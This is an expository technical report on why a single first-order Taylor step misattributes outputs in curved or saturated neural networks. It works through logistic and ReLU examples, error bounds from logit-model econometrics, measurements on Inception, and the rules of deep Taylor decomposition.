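# Why a single first-order Taylor step fails in neural network attribution, and what replaces it

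## Attribution, link functions and the first-order Taylor step

Attribution divides a model's output, or a change in that output, into one number for each input. Each number is the amount that input contributed, and it is negative if the input lowered the output. People use attribution on trained neural networks, whose outputs are otherwise hard to explain, to learn, for example, which pixels led an image classifier to report a cat or which clinical measurements led to a predicted diagnosis. Researchers divide outputs among a network's hidden components in the same way.

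Many attribution methods use a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line that touches it at one point. They do this because the output of a linear function is easy to divide among several inputs. Izzo (2019), in *Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models*, objected that a single line does not always fit the functions inside a neural network. Whether that does any harm depends on how curved the functions are and how far from the point of contact the line is used.

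### The linear case

Suppose a linear model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as 300, plus 12 for every square metre, minus 40 for every kilometre from the city centre. It predicts 820 for a flat of 50 square metres at 2 kilometres, and 940 for one of 70 square metres at 5 kilometres. The extra 20 square metres contribute 12 × 20 = 240 to the difference, and the extra 3 kilometres contribute −40 × 3 = −120. These add up to exactly 120, the difference between the two predictions. The constant 300 drops out because both predictions include it.

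The smaller flat is the baseline, the reference input against which we compare the input being explained. Let x be the explained input, x′ the baseline and wᵢ the weight of input i. The attribution of input i is then wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). This attribution is exact because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. An extra 20 square metres adds 240 in both the centre and the suburbs, whether we change the area before or after the distance.

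Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that practitioners regularly inspect such products of coefficient and feature value when they debug linear models. For a neural network, the natural counterpart of the coefficients is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each input. They explain that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence, and for image classifiers they suggest an entirely black image.

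### A unit and its link function

A typical unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function G:

y = G(b·x), where b·x = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Machine learning researchers call G the activation function. Izzo calls it the link function, as does this report. Statisticians use "link function" for the inverse of G. In a generalized linear model, their standard extension of linear regression, the link function g turns the expected outcome into the weighted sum b·x, so the prediction is g⁻¹(b·x) and the activation function is the inverse link. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) follows this convention. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) gives the same definition but a few lines later describes logistic regression as using a "sigmoid link", although the sigmoid is the activation function. The looser usage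 is fairly common, so a reader who moves between the two literatures has to check which function an author means.

The logistic function, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), is a good link function on which to test attribution methods. It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at u = 0 and almost flat far away from it. Its inverse is the logit, which is why statisticians speak of logit models. Take a unit with two inputs and both weights equal to 1:

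y = s(x₁ + x₂), baseline (0, 0), explained input (1, 3)

The weighted sum goes from 0 to 4, and the output goes from 0.500 to 0.982. An attribution method has to divide the 0.482 increase in output between x₁ and x₂.

The method from the rent example fails here because the unit's slope isn't constant. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 0, the output rises by 0.231. If x₂ is already 3, the same move raises the output by only 0.029. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of the same form with both inputs equal to 1. In that case symmetry determines the shares, because inputs with the same role and the same value should get the same share. That argument doesn't apply when the inputs are 1 and 3.

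### One step and its remainder

Taylor's theorem gives a way to put one slope in place of many. For a smooth function f and a point x̃,

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

The sum is the linear part, with one term for each input, and the remainder ε is the approximation error. A one-step expansion uses this formula once to cover the whole distance from x̃ to x, with derivatives from a single point. For a unit y = G(b·x), the term for input i is G′(b·x̃) · bᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), which is the attribution in a linear model multiplied by the slope of the link function G at b·x̃. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret each term as combining two conditions, that the input differs from its reference value and that the output is sensitive to it. They recommend the approximation for simple models with limited nonlinearity.

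For a single unit the remainder has a compact form, provided that G has a second derivative:

ε = ½ G″(c) · (b·x − b·x̃)²

Here c is some value between the two weighted sums. If the link function is linear, G″ = 0 and there is no remainder. Otherwise the remainder grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance between the sums, so a first-order step that is accurate over a short distance can be very inaccurate over a long one.

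The expansion point x̃ is called the root point. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) choose x̃ so that f(x̃) = 0, which gives the point its name and removes the constant term, leaving only the inputs' terms and the remainder. In their example, the input is a photograph of a building, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the surroundings unchanged.

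The baseline is the input with which x is compared, and the root point is the input at which the derivatives are taken. The two often coincide, but a method may compare x with a baseline and take its derivatives at x. For classifiers, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, look for root points where the classifier is maximally uncertain, and they subtract 0.5 from outputs that are probabilities. The baseline (0, 0) in the logistic example is also a root point by this rule, because the output there is exactly 0.5.

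Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 0 is a root, not only (0, 0). Bach and colleagues advise choosing a root close to x to keep the remainder small, and the root nearest to x = (1, 3) is (−1, 1). Both inputs change by 2 between (−1, 1) and x, whereas from (0, 0) x₁ changes by 1 and x₂ by 3. The weighted sum rises from 0 to 4 in both cases, so the remainder is the same, but the attributions differ. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from the choice of reference, not from how well a line fits a curve.

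### Completeness

An attribution is complete if its values add up to the output change being explained, f(x) − f(x′). Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap (a set of pixel attributions) conservative if its values add up to f(x), which is the same condition when the output at the baseline is zero. One-step attributions taken from the baseline differ from f(x) − f(x′) by exactly ε. In the deep Taylor paper, Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the plain, whole-function version of their method is not conservative for general functions, because the higher-order terms need not vanish.

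This makes completeness a convenient test, because the difference between the output change and the sum of the attributions is the remainder. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a sanity check, which is about right, because an attribution can be complete and still be useless.

Montavon and colleagues show this with a deliberately uninformative method that gives each of the d pixels in an image the same relevance, f(x)/d. The relevances sum to f(x) for every image and none is negative, so this uniform heatmap meets both of their formal requirements. Yet in a picture of a cat, a pixel of wall would count as much as a pixel of the cat's face. They add a second method, which assigns the entire output to the first pixel and also meets both requirements. In the logistic example, the two methods give (0.241, 0.241) and (0.482, 0). Montavon and colleagues conclude that it is impossible in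 practice to list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest.

This problem can occur even with a linear function. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for linear classifiers that divides the total in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the rent difference of 120, where the true contributions are 240 and −120, the rule gives 80 and 40. The sum is correct, but the longer distance now appears to have raised the rent. Similarly, someone could scale up the attributions from a one-step method with a large remainder until they matched the total, and they would then pass the completeness check.

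What else should one require? Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is. They do prove something useful about the methods that satisfy three common conditions: completeness, zero attribution for inputs that never affect the output, and linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions). The uniform heatmap fails the condition on irrelevant inputs. For a twice continuously differentiable function, every method that meets all three gives

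gradient at x₀ × (x − x′) + the method's attribution of the remainder

where x₀ is any point one likes for the expansion. It follows that two such methods with the same baseline agree about the linear part and can differ only in how they divide the remainder. With a further continuity assumption, and inputs between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the size of that second part by a multiple of the function's largest curvature. If the function is nearly straight, the choice of method hardly matters. If it is strongly curved, the remainder may hold most of the answer, and a one-step method throws it away.

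### Why methods stop at first order

The obvious remedy is to keep more terms of the Taylor expansion. It works for the total but makes the division harder. Take the link function G(u) = u² with the same inputs as before, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 16. The slope at the baseline is zero, so the first-order terms are both zero and the remainder is the whole 16. The second-order expansion is exact:

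(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ = 1 + 9 + 6

The 1 clearly belongs to x₁ and the 9 to x₂. The 6 comes from the product of the two inputs and would vanish if either were zero. Splitting the 6 equally gives attributions of 4 and 12, while splitting it in the ratio of the inputs gives 2.5 and 13.5. Taylor's theorem provides no reason to prefer either split.

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) calls terms like the 1 and the 9 independent, and terms like the 6 interactive. In large models, interactive terms far outnumber independent ones. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, which form about 1.26 billion pairs at second order alone. Montavon and colleagues say they drop everything beyond first order because most of the higher terms involve several pixels at once and are difficult to redistribute.

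Izzo goes further and argues that anyone who wants contributions that sum to the output needs to cut the expansion at first order. That seems too strong. Independent terms of any order involve only one input, so *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) assigns them to that input. Only the interactive terms, which involve several inputs, need a sharing rule. Another option is to score pairs of inputs, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) does by applying an attribution method twice. Samek and colleagues show a case where pairs are useful. A network judges two photographs of aeroplanes to be similar, and the explanation links the front of one plane with the front of the other. But to find how much a single pixel contributed, one still has to divide the pair scores among the individual inputs.

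### The 2019 objection

First-order terms are easy to assign, but they leave a remainder. Izzo objects that in deep Taylor decomposition this remainder can be too large, because a single first-order step sometimes fits the link function poorly. The objection applies to curved link functions such as the logistic, and Izzo exempts linear functions and the ReLU, max(0, u), which consists of two straight pieces. For the curved functions, Izzo proposes keeping the first-order terms but taking many small steps.

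Explaining a nonlinear model through its Taylor expansion is older than deep learning. Denk and Finkel (1992), in *The Aggregate Impact of Explanatory Variables in Logit and Linear Probability Models*, used a Taylor polynomial in political science to measure how changes in explanatory variables shift the probabilities that a logit model predicts. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that the Oaxaca decomposition, which labour economists use to analyse wage gaps between groups, is a first-order Taylor expansion in the linear case. They extended it to nonlinear models, where they expected a remainder in all but contrived decompositions. Montavon and colleagues cite that work as a theoretical foundation and apply the expansion to neural networks one unit at a time. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, later replaced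 the Taylor step with the mean value theorem, which uses the slope at a point between the two being compared and leaves no remainder.

Izzo did not measure how large the error becomes in a neural network. The paper's only evidence for the objection is the 1992 logit study.

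## How far one step misses, in one unit and in a network

In the logistic example, the weighted sum rises by 4 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), and the output rises by 0.482. A one-step expansion estimates the output's rise by multiplying 4 by the slope at one point. The slope of the logistic function is s(1 − s), where s is the output. At the baseline the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the estimate is 1.000. At the input it is 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, so the estimate is 0.071.

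The estimate from the slope at the baseline is more than twice the true increase and would put the output at 1.5, although the logistic function never reaches 1. The estimate from the slope at the input is 15% of the true increase.

### Curvature and saturation

Both errors arise because the slope keeps falling as the input rises from 0 to 4. A step from the baseline of 0 applies the steepest slope to the whole distance and overshoots, while a step that uses the slope at 4 applies the flattest and undershoots. The exact increase requires the average slope, which is 0.482/4 = 0.1205.

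The remainder formula gives an error of 8G″(c) over a distance of 4. The second derivative of the logistic function never exceeds 0.0962 in size, so the error can't be larger than 0.77. The actual errors are 0.518 with the slope at the baseline and 0.411 with the slope at the input. A shorter step from the same baseline has a much smaller error, 0.019 when the weighted sum rises by 1 and 0.119 when it rises by 2.

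The same reasoning applies to a whole network. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) considers masking some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's input. It proves that if the resulting change in log-likelihood is estimated from the gradient alone, the error is quadratic in the size of the input change and proportional to the curvature between the original and masked inputs. Many small first-order steps would remove this error, as would second-order information. The paper says that only second-order information can remove it, which is true if the estimate uses a single gradient.

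A function saturates when it flattens out, so its derivative is near zero even though its output has changed a lot. The logistic unit is already largely saturated at a weighted sum of 4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a more extreme example with one input, f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Between 0 and 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the derivative at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input makes the input look almost irrelevant. They consider every purely local method vulnerable, including the raw gradient, gradient times input, and single-step Integrated Gradients (the full method averages gradients along a path).

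Taking the derivative at the other end does not help. The slope of 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at 0 is 5, which gives about five times the true change. For a function that rises and levels off, the steep end can give a worse estimate, because its derivative can overshoot by any amount, while the error from the flat end is at most the whole change.

### How far a step can safely go

Denk and Finkel designed their Taylor-based measure for logit models to describe changes in whole populations. Given a real or hypothetical change in the distribution of the explanatory variables, it computes the aggregate change in the probability of an outcome and each variable's contribution to that change. They tested it with simulations and a controlled validation on an empirical example. The results could differ substantially from those of the equivalent measure for a linear probability model, which fits a straight line to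 the same yes-or-no outcomes.

Denk and Finkel applied this work to presidential voting in a 1972–76 panel survey. Izzo reports their advice that a second-order expansion is enough when the change in a variable, multiplied by its coefficient, is at most 0.5, and that larger changes should be split into smaller steps.

This advice concerns second-order expansions, while Izzo's objection is to first-order ones, and the difference matters for changes of this size. Suppose a logit model predicts a probability of 0.1 and one variable then adds 0.5 to the weighted sum. The probability rises by 0.0548. The first-order estimate of the rise is 0.0450, which is 18% too low, while the second-order estimate is 0.0540, which is 1.5% too low. For a single variable and a change of at most 0.5, the second-order estimate is within 5% whatever the starting probability, so the limit looks well chosen.

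The limit is less safe when several variables move together, because it applies to each variable separately and Izzo, Denk and Finkel drop the products of different variables from the expansion. If two variables each add 0.5, from the same starting probability of 0.1, the true rise is 0.132. The second-order expansion gives 0.108 without the product term, which is again 18% too low, and 0.126 with it.

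For a first-order step there is an exact formula. Daly, in *Approximating the marginal effect of discrete regressors in logit models*, derived it in response to an econometrics textbook. In the textbook, William Greene had described the derivative as an "often surprisingly accurate" guide to the effect of a discrete change. Let p be the probability before the change and z the change in the weighted sum. In a logit model, adding z to the weighted sum multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by eᶻ. The new probability is therefore peᶻ/(1 + p(eᶻ − 1)), and subtracting p gives

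true change = p(1 − p)(eᶻ − 1) / (1 + p(eᶻ − 1))

The slope at the starting point is p(1 − p), so

one-step estimate = p(1 − p)z

Dividing the estimate by the true change and subtracting 1 leaves the proportionate error:

z/(eᶻ − 1) + pz − 1

With p = 0.5 and z = 4, this is 0.075 + 2 − 1 = 1.075, so the step from the baseline in the logistic example overshoots by 107%. For the slope at the input, p = 0.982 and z = −4, and the error is −85%. Daly changed one variable at a time, but the derivation uses only the total change in the weighted sum, so it holds for a unit with any number of inputs.

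Daly solved for the values of z at which one step is accurate to within 5%:

| Starting probability p | Range of z around zero | Second range of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.12 to 0.13 | 9.49 to 10.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 to 0.18 | 4.50 to 5.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 to 0.28 | 2.33 to 2.96 |
| 0.4 | −0.38 to 1.64 | none |
| 0.5 | −0.78 to 0.78 | none |

Probabilities above 0.5 mirror those below, so at 0.9 the range around zero runs from −0.13 to 0.12. One step is good enough to reach about 0.69 from a probability of 0.5, but only 0.112 from 0.1.

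Expanding the error formula for small z gives an error of approximately (p − ½)z + z²/12, which depends strongly on the starting point. At p = 0.5 the logistic curve has no curvature, so the first term vanishes and the error grows only with the square of z. At any other p, the error initially grows in proportion to z. At p = 0.1, for example, it is about −0.4z, which reaches −5% at z = 0.125.

In the second ranges, the estimate is accurate only by coincidence. From p = 0.1, the tangent line has a slope of 0.09 and reaches 1 after a step of z = 10. The logistic curve has also nearly reached 1 by then, so the estimated change is right to within a tenth of a percent. At z = 5, however, the estimated change is 47% too low. The estimate can therefore be accurate for a long step and badly wrong for a shorter one.

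Daly also considered the case that Greene thought favourable, a yes-or-no variable in a model whose other variables are at their averages. If the variable's coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, and the average outcome anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, one step has about a 50% chance of being within 5%. Daly calls the approximation risky and recommends calculating the change exactly, which takes hardly any more work. The exact calculation is enough for an economist who changes one variable, but in attribution many inputs change at once, and the total change must also be divided among them.

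### More Taylor terms

If first order is too crude, one might expect a higher order to do better. In the logistic example it does worse. Around u = 0 the logistic function has the Taylor series

s(u) = 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + u⁵/480 − …

The second derivative at the baseline, u = 0, is zero, so a second-order correction there leaves the estimate for u = 4 at 1.000. Adding the third-order term changes the estimate to −0.333, the fifth-order term changes it to 1.800, and the seventh-order term changes it to −1.654. The true value is 0.482, so each of these three terms increases the error.

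A Taylor series converges only out to the nearest point, real or complex, where the function breaks down. The logistic function is smooth for every real number, but its denominator, 1 + e⁻ᵘ, is zero at u = πi and u = −πi. Both points are π away from 0, so the series around 0 converges only when u is between −π and π. The weighted sum of 4 is outside that range, but Denk and Finkel's limit of 0.5 is far inside it, which is why a second-order expansion works well there.

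The series around the input converges over a wider range. The distance from 4 to πi is √(16 + π²), or about 5.09, so this series does converge at the baseline, but slowly. With one to five terms, the estimated increase is 0.071, 0.207, 0.375, 0.518 and 0.595. The fourth estimate is within 8% of the true value, but the fifth is off by 23%. Someone who didn't know the true value couldn't tell to stop at four terms.

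### What the error does to the ranking within one unit

The error described so far is in the total, but many users of attribution care more about which inputs matter most. For a single unit, a one-step expansion gets that right, because every input's attribution contains the same slope, and a wrong slope multiplies them all by the same factor.

Bazen and colleagues rely on this in their exact decomposition. They show that, for any function of one weighted sum, each input's contribution is its contribution in the linear model multiplied by the same number, the change in output divided by the change in the weighted sum. In the logistic example this gives about 0.12 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. Using the slope at the baseline instead gives 0.25 and 0.75, and using the slope at the input gives 0.018 and 0.053. In all three cases x₂ gets three quarters of the total, so one step is enough to rank the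 inputs of a plain logistic regression.

There are exceptions. If the slope at the chosen point is exactly zero, all the attributions are zero and there is no ranking. If the link function falls before it rises, the slope can have the wrong sign. For G(u) = u² and a weighted sum that goes from −1 to 3, the output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. But the slope at −1 is −2, so the one-step estimate is a fall of 8, and every input's attribution has the wrong sign.

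Gradient times input can also distort comparisons between inputs. In the same logistic unit, it gives x₁ an attribution of 0.018 at (1, 3) and 0.197 at (1, 0), so x₁ appears to matter eleven times as much at the second input, although its value is the same. With average slopes, the attributions are 0.121 and 0.231, a ratio of less than two. A doctor comparing the role of one measurement in two patients' predictions could be misled in this way even if the ranking of measurements within each patient was correct.

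### How a network reverses the ranking

A network has many units, and each one has its own slope. Take two logistic units whose outputs add up:

f(x₁, x₂) = s(6x₁) + s(x₂), baseline (0, 0), explained input (1, 1)

Each input feeds its own unit, so there is only one way to divide the total between them. x₁ raises the first unit's output by s(6) − s(0) = 0.498, and x₂ raises the second unit's output by 0.231, so x₁ contributes more than twice as much as x₂.

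Gradient times input gives 0.015 for x₁ and 0.197 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first by a factor of 13, even though x₁ has the larger effect. x₁ has pushed its unit to a weighted sum of 6, where the logistic curve is saturated and almost flat, so the first-order step loses 97% of x₁'s contribution. The weighted sum in x₂'s unit is only 1, and the step loses 15% of x₂'s contribution.

Scaling the attributions up to sum to the true total of 0.729 gives 0.051 and 0.678. These values satisfy completeness but are still in the wrong order.

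The slopes at the baseline give attributions of 1.5 and 0.25. The order is right this time, but x₁'s contribution is three times too large. In a network with output s(6x₁) + 3s(x₂), the order is wrong too: the true contributions are 0.498 and 0.693, but the slopes at the baseline give 1.5 and 0.75. Taking the derivative at either end of the interval can therefore rank the inputs wrongly.

When units feed into one another, the errors multiply. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. Average slopes combine in the same way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) proved a chain rule for them in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where each function in the chain contributes its change in output divided by its change in input.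 Both products contain the same weights, so the gradient's contribution along a path is wrong by a factor equal to the product of each unit's local slope divided by its average slope.

For instance, let h be the output of the logistic example, which rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and pass it to another logistic unit, y = s(8(h − 0.5)). The final output rises from 0.5 to 0.979. Gradient times input recovers 15% of the change at the first unit and 16% at the second, so across both it recovers only about 2.4% (0.15 × 0.16). The attributions total 0.011, while the output changes by 0.479. If the slopes are taken at the baseline instead, each unit overshoots by a factor of about 2, and the attributions total 2.0, over four times the actual change.

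Even moderate errors compound in a deep network. If each of ten units in a row loses 20% of the contribution passing through it, only 11% is left at the end. Overshooting at one unit can cancel undershooting at another, but there is no reason to expect that. The combined error generally differs from path to path, so it distorts the attributions relative to one another as well as in total.

### Saturation with ReLUs

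Izzo's exemption for the ReLU holds only if the step stays on one of its two straight pieces. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to x. The gradient at the baseline is 1, which gives an attribution of 2. The correct attribution is 1, because the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input.

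*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats this example from the Integrated Gradients paper and gives the Integrated Gradients attribution as 2, which must be a mistake. The gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so its average is ½, and multiplying by the input difference of 2 gives 1.

With two inputs, deleting or adding inputs one at a time can mislead as well as gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there, so deleting inputs one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Adding each input alone to the baseline (0, 0) gives it a score of 1, although adding both raises the output by only 1 in total.

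All these procedures would agree on a linear function with a constant added. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves this for three scoring rules: inserting a feature into the baseline, removing it from the full input, and multiplying the gradient by the input. For other functions, it bounds the error of all three by how much the gradient varies. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, the gradient jumps from 1 to 0, and the two inputs score (1, 1) under insertion but (0, 0) under both removal and gradient times input.

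A ReLU can also produce an attribution that is far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the output and the gradient are zero. Just above, the output is still tiny but the gradient is 1, so a very small increase in x makes gradient times input jump from 0 to slightly more than 10. The method would assign −10 to the constant to make up the difference between this attribution and the output.

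The constants inside the ReLUs, called biases, cause both effects. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output changes linearly between the zero input and x, and one step from x back to zero is exact. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite theoretical and experimental results that common attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. These results would suggest that saturation rarely matters in practice, but measurements on an image classifier suggest otherwise.

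### Saturation measured in trained networks

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a blog post on Integrated Gradients, measures the remainder for one photograph. Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, gave the label "fireboat" a score of 0.999961. With a black image as the baseline, the attributions should add up to almost all of that score. The products of gradient and pixel value, summed over the whole image, came to 0.000046, so a single first-order step accounted for less than one part in 20,000 of the output.

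To account for the rest, Unofficial Google Data Science dimmed the photograph in stages, multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. The score rose steeply at low α and was flat from about 0.2 onwards. The original photograph, at α = 1, is well inside the flat range.

The gradient at the photograph also seems to have ranked the pixels poorly. It highlighted pixels below a bridge, which seemed to have nothing to do with a fireboat. In the dimmed images, where the score was still rising, the largest gradients were on the boat and its spout of water. This comparison relies on judging by eye which pixels should matter, and a network may well use parts of an image that a person would ignore.

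Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested that possibility on another photograph, which Inception had labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The strongest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network had not needed them. They then computed the gradients for the altered image, and most of the strong ones were still outside the camera.

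Sundararajan and colleagues also checked how common saturation is by plotting the score of the top label against α for 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Every curve flattened, most of them by α = 0.2, including those for images whose final score was well below 1. The activations in the intermediate layers flattened too, and so did the raw scores, which the softmax at the end of the network turns into probabilities that cannot exceed 1. This makes it harder to dismiss the fireboat result as an artefact of the output scale. However, they did not report how much of each score the gradient missed.

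A good network can saturate even though saturated units learn badly. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If they are right, one step from the input would tend to be least accurate for the network's most confident predictions.

The same thing happened in a language model that predicted the next word. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient scores of the four preceding words added up to only 0.0031, and "more" scored −0.0009, as if it had made "than" slightly less likely. When Sundararajan and colleagues added up gradients along the path from a zero input, "more" scored 0.6609. They also scaled the word vectors of 20 test passages as they had scaled the pixels. In all but one, the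 probability started near zero, fluctuated in the middle and was flat around α = 1.

Some networks saturate later than Inception. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the output is flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. The actual molecule is at α = 1, so a gradient taken at the input misses most of the change in this network too.

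## Deep Taylor decomposition: one step at every neuron

A single Taylor step across a saturated network can miss almost the whole output. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead takes a separate step at each neuron, working backwards from the output. It divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, and so on until it reaches the pixels.

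### Problems with expanding the whole network

Montavon and colleagues note that searching for a whole network's nearest root point is slow if the network is large, and can fail because the optimisation problem may not be convex. The nearest root may also be uninformative. Changes too small for a person to notice can drastically alter a network's output, so the root can look just like the original image. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, list this problem among the reasons the method's inventors gave for avoiding a whole-network expansion. Another reason was that a deep network's gradient is much noisier than its output.

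*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the gradient problem with the function max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network without biases can compute exactly. Gradient times input gives attributions of (4, 0) at the point (4, 3.9) and (0, 4) at (3.9, 4). Both attributions are complete, but a slight change in the input moves the entire attribution from x₁ to x₂. Deep Taylor decomposition of the same network gives (2.05, 1.95) and (1.95, 2.05), which seems more sensible for two nearly equal inputs.

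A single neuron is much easier to expand than a network. It has one weighted sum and one link function, and for a ReLU, finding a root means solving one linear equation.

Montavon and colleagues compared the two approaches on images that showed two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden ReLUs to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. They expanded the whole network around the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The total of the resulting attributions fell short of the output by a large fraction, while the deep Taylor attributions added up to it. In a deeper network, the whole-network heatmaps became noisy and incomplete, while the deep Taylor heatmaps stayed much the same. The correct totals are weak evidence for deep Taylor decomposition because its rules guarantee them.

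### The backward pass

The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. Now take any neuron k whose relevance Rₖ is known, and treat Rₖ as a function of the activations aⱼ in the layer below. Find a root point ã at which this function is zero, and expand around it. The first-order term for neuron j is the message from k to j:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (∂Rₖ/∂aⱼ)(ã) · (aⱼ − ãⱼ)

Neuron j usually feeds several neurons, and its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them. Once every neuron in the layer has its relevance, the procedure repeats one layer down.

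Each neuron k has its own root point. If every neuron's messages add up to its relevance Rₖ, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the pixels' relevances add up to the network's output. In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this with electric current, which is conserved at every junction of a circuit and therefore across the whole circuit.

### The rule for a ReLU neuron

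Consider a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias θ:

a = max(0, w·x + θ), with θ ≤ 0

Suppose that the network's output is a sum of such neurons, so that each neuron's relevance R equals its activation a. If the neuron is off, it has no relevance to pass on. If it is on, start at x and move in some direction v until the output reaches zero:

x̃ = x − tv, where w·x̃ + θ = 0

Solving for t gives t = (w·x + θ)/(w·v) = R/(w·v). While the neuron is on, its slope with respect to input i is wᵢ, so the first-order term is

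Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢvᵢ / (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) · R

The fractions add up to 1, so the attribution is complete. There is no remainder, because the neuron is linear from x to the bend where it switches off. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a workshop paper on the method, uses the term "active set" to mean the inputs that turn the neuron on.

The root has to lie on the bend, and the slope has to come from the active side. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the zero input, which Montavon and colleagues offer as a guaranteed root, does not work when the bias is negative. Both the output and the slope are zero there, so every first-order term would vanish.

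The remaining choice is the direction v. The w-squared rule uses v = w, which leads to the nearest root and divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues recommend it for inputs that can take any real value. For a hidden layer, whose inputs are ReLU outputs and so never negative, they use the z-plus rule. This rule shrinks only the inputs with positive weights, so no input becomes negative on the way to the root, and it divides the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions wᵢxᵢ. For pixels, whose values are bounded, another version moves each pixel towards whichever limit lowers the neuron's output.

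For example, let x = (3, 1, 2), w = (1, 2, −1) and θ = −1. The weighted sum is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the activation is 2. The table also includes the z rule, which shrinks all inputs in proportion, and the gamma rule, which lies between z and z-plus and here doubles the positive weights.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Attributions of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (1, 2, −1) | (2.67, 0.33, 2.33) | 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 |
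| z | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0.33, 0.67) | 2, 1.33, −1.33 |
| gamma, γ = 1 | (6, 2, 2) | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 1, −0.5 |
| z-plus | (3, 1, 0) | (1.8, 0.6, 2) | 1.2, 0.8, 0 |
| pixels from 0 to 4 | (3, 1, −2) | (2.14, 0.71, 2.57) | 0.86, 0.57, 0.57 |

Every expansion in the table is exact and every row adds up to 2, but x₂ ranks first under the w-squared rule and x₁ under the others, and the attribution of x₃ ranges from −1.33 to 0.57. This attribution can be positive despite the negative weight because x₃ is 2.33 at the root point for the w-squared rule and 2 at the input, and lowering x₃ raises the output.

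Summing the messages from several neurons can also give misleading relevances. Suppose we add a second neuron with weights −1, 3 and 1 and bias −1. Its activation is 1, so the two activations sum to 3. Under the z-plus rule, the first neuron sends 1.2, 0.8 and 0 to the inputs, and the second sends 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The relevances are then 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which again sum to the output, 3.

But setting x₁ to zero would raise the output from 3 to 4. This would switch off the first neuron, but it would also stop x₁ from suppressing the second, whose activation would rise from 1 to 4. The z-plus rule counts only the positive effect of x₁, so a heatmap would show x₁ as supporting the output.

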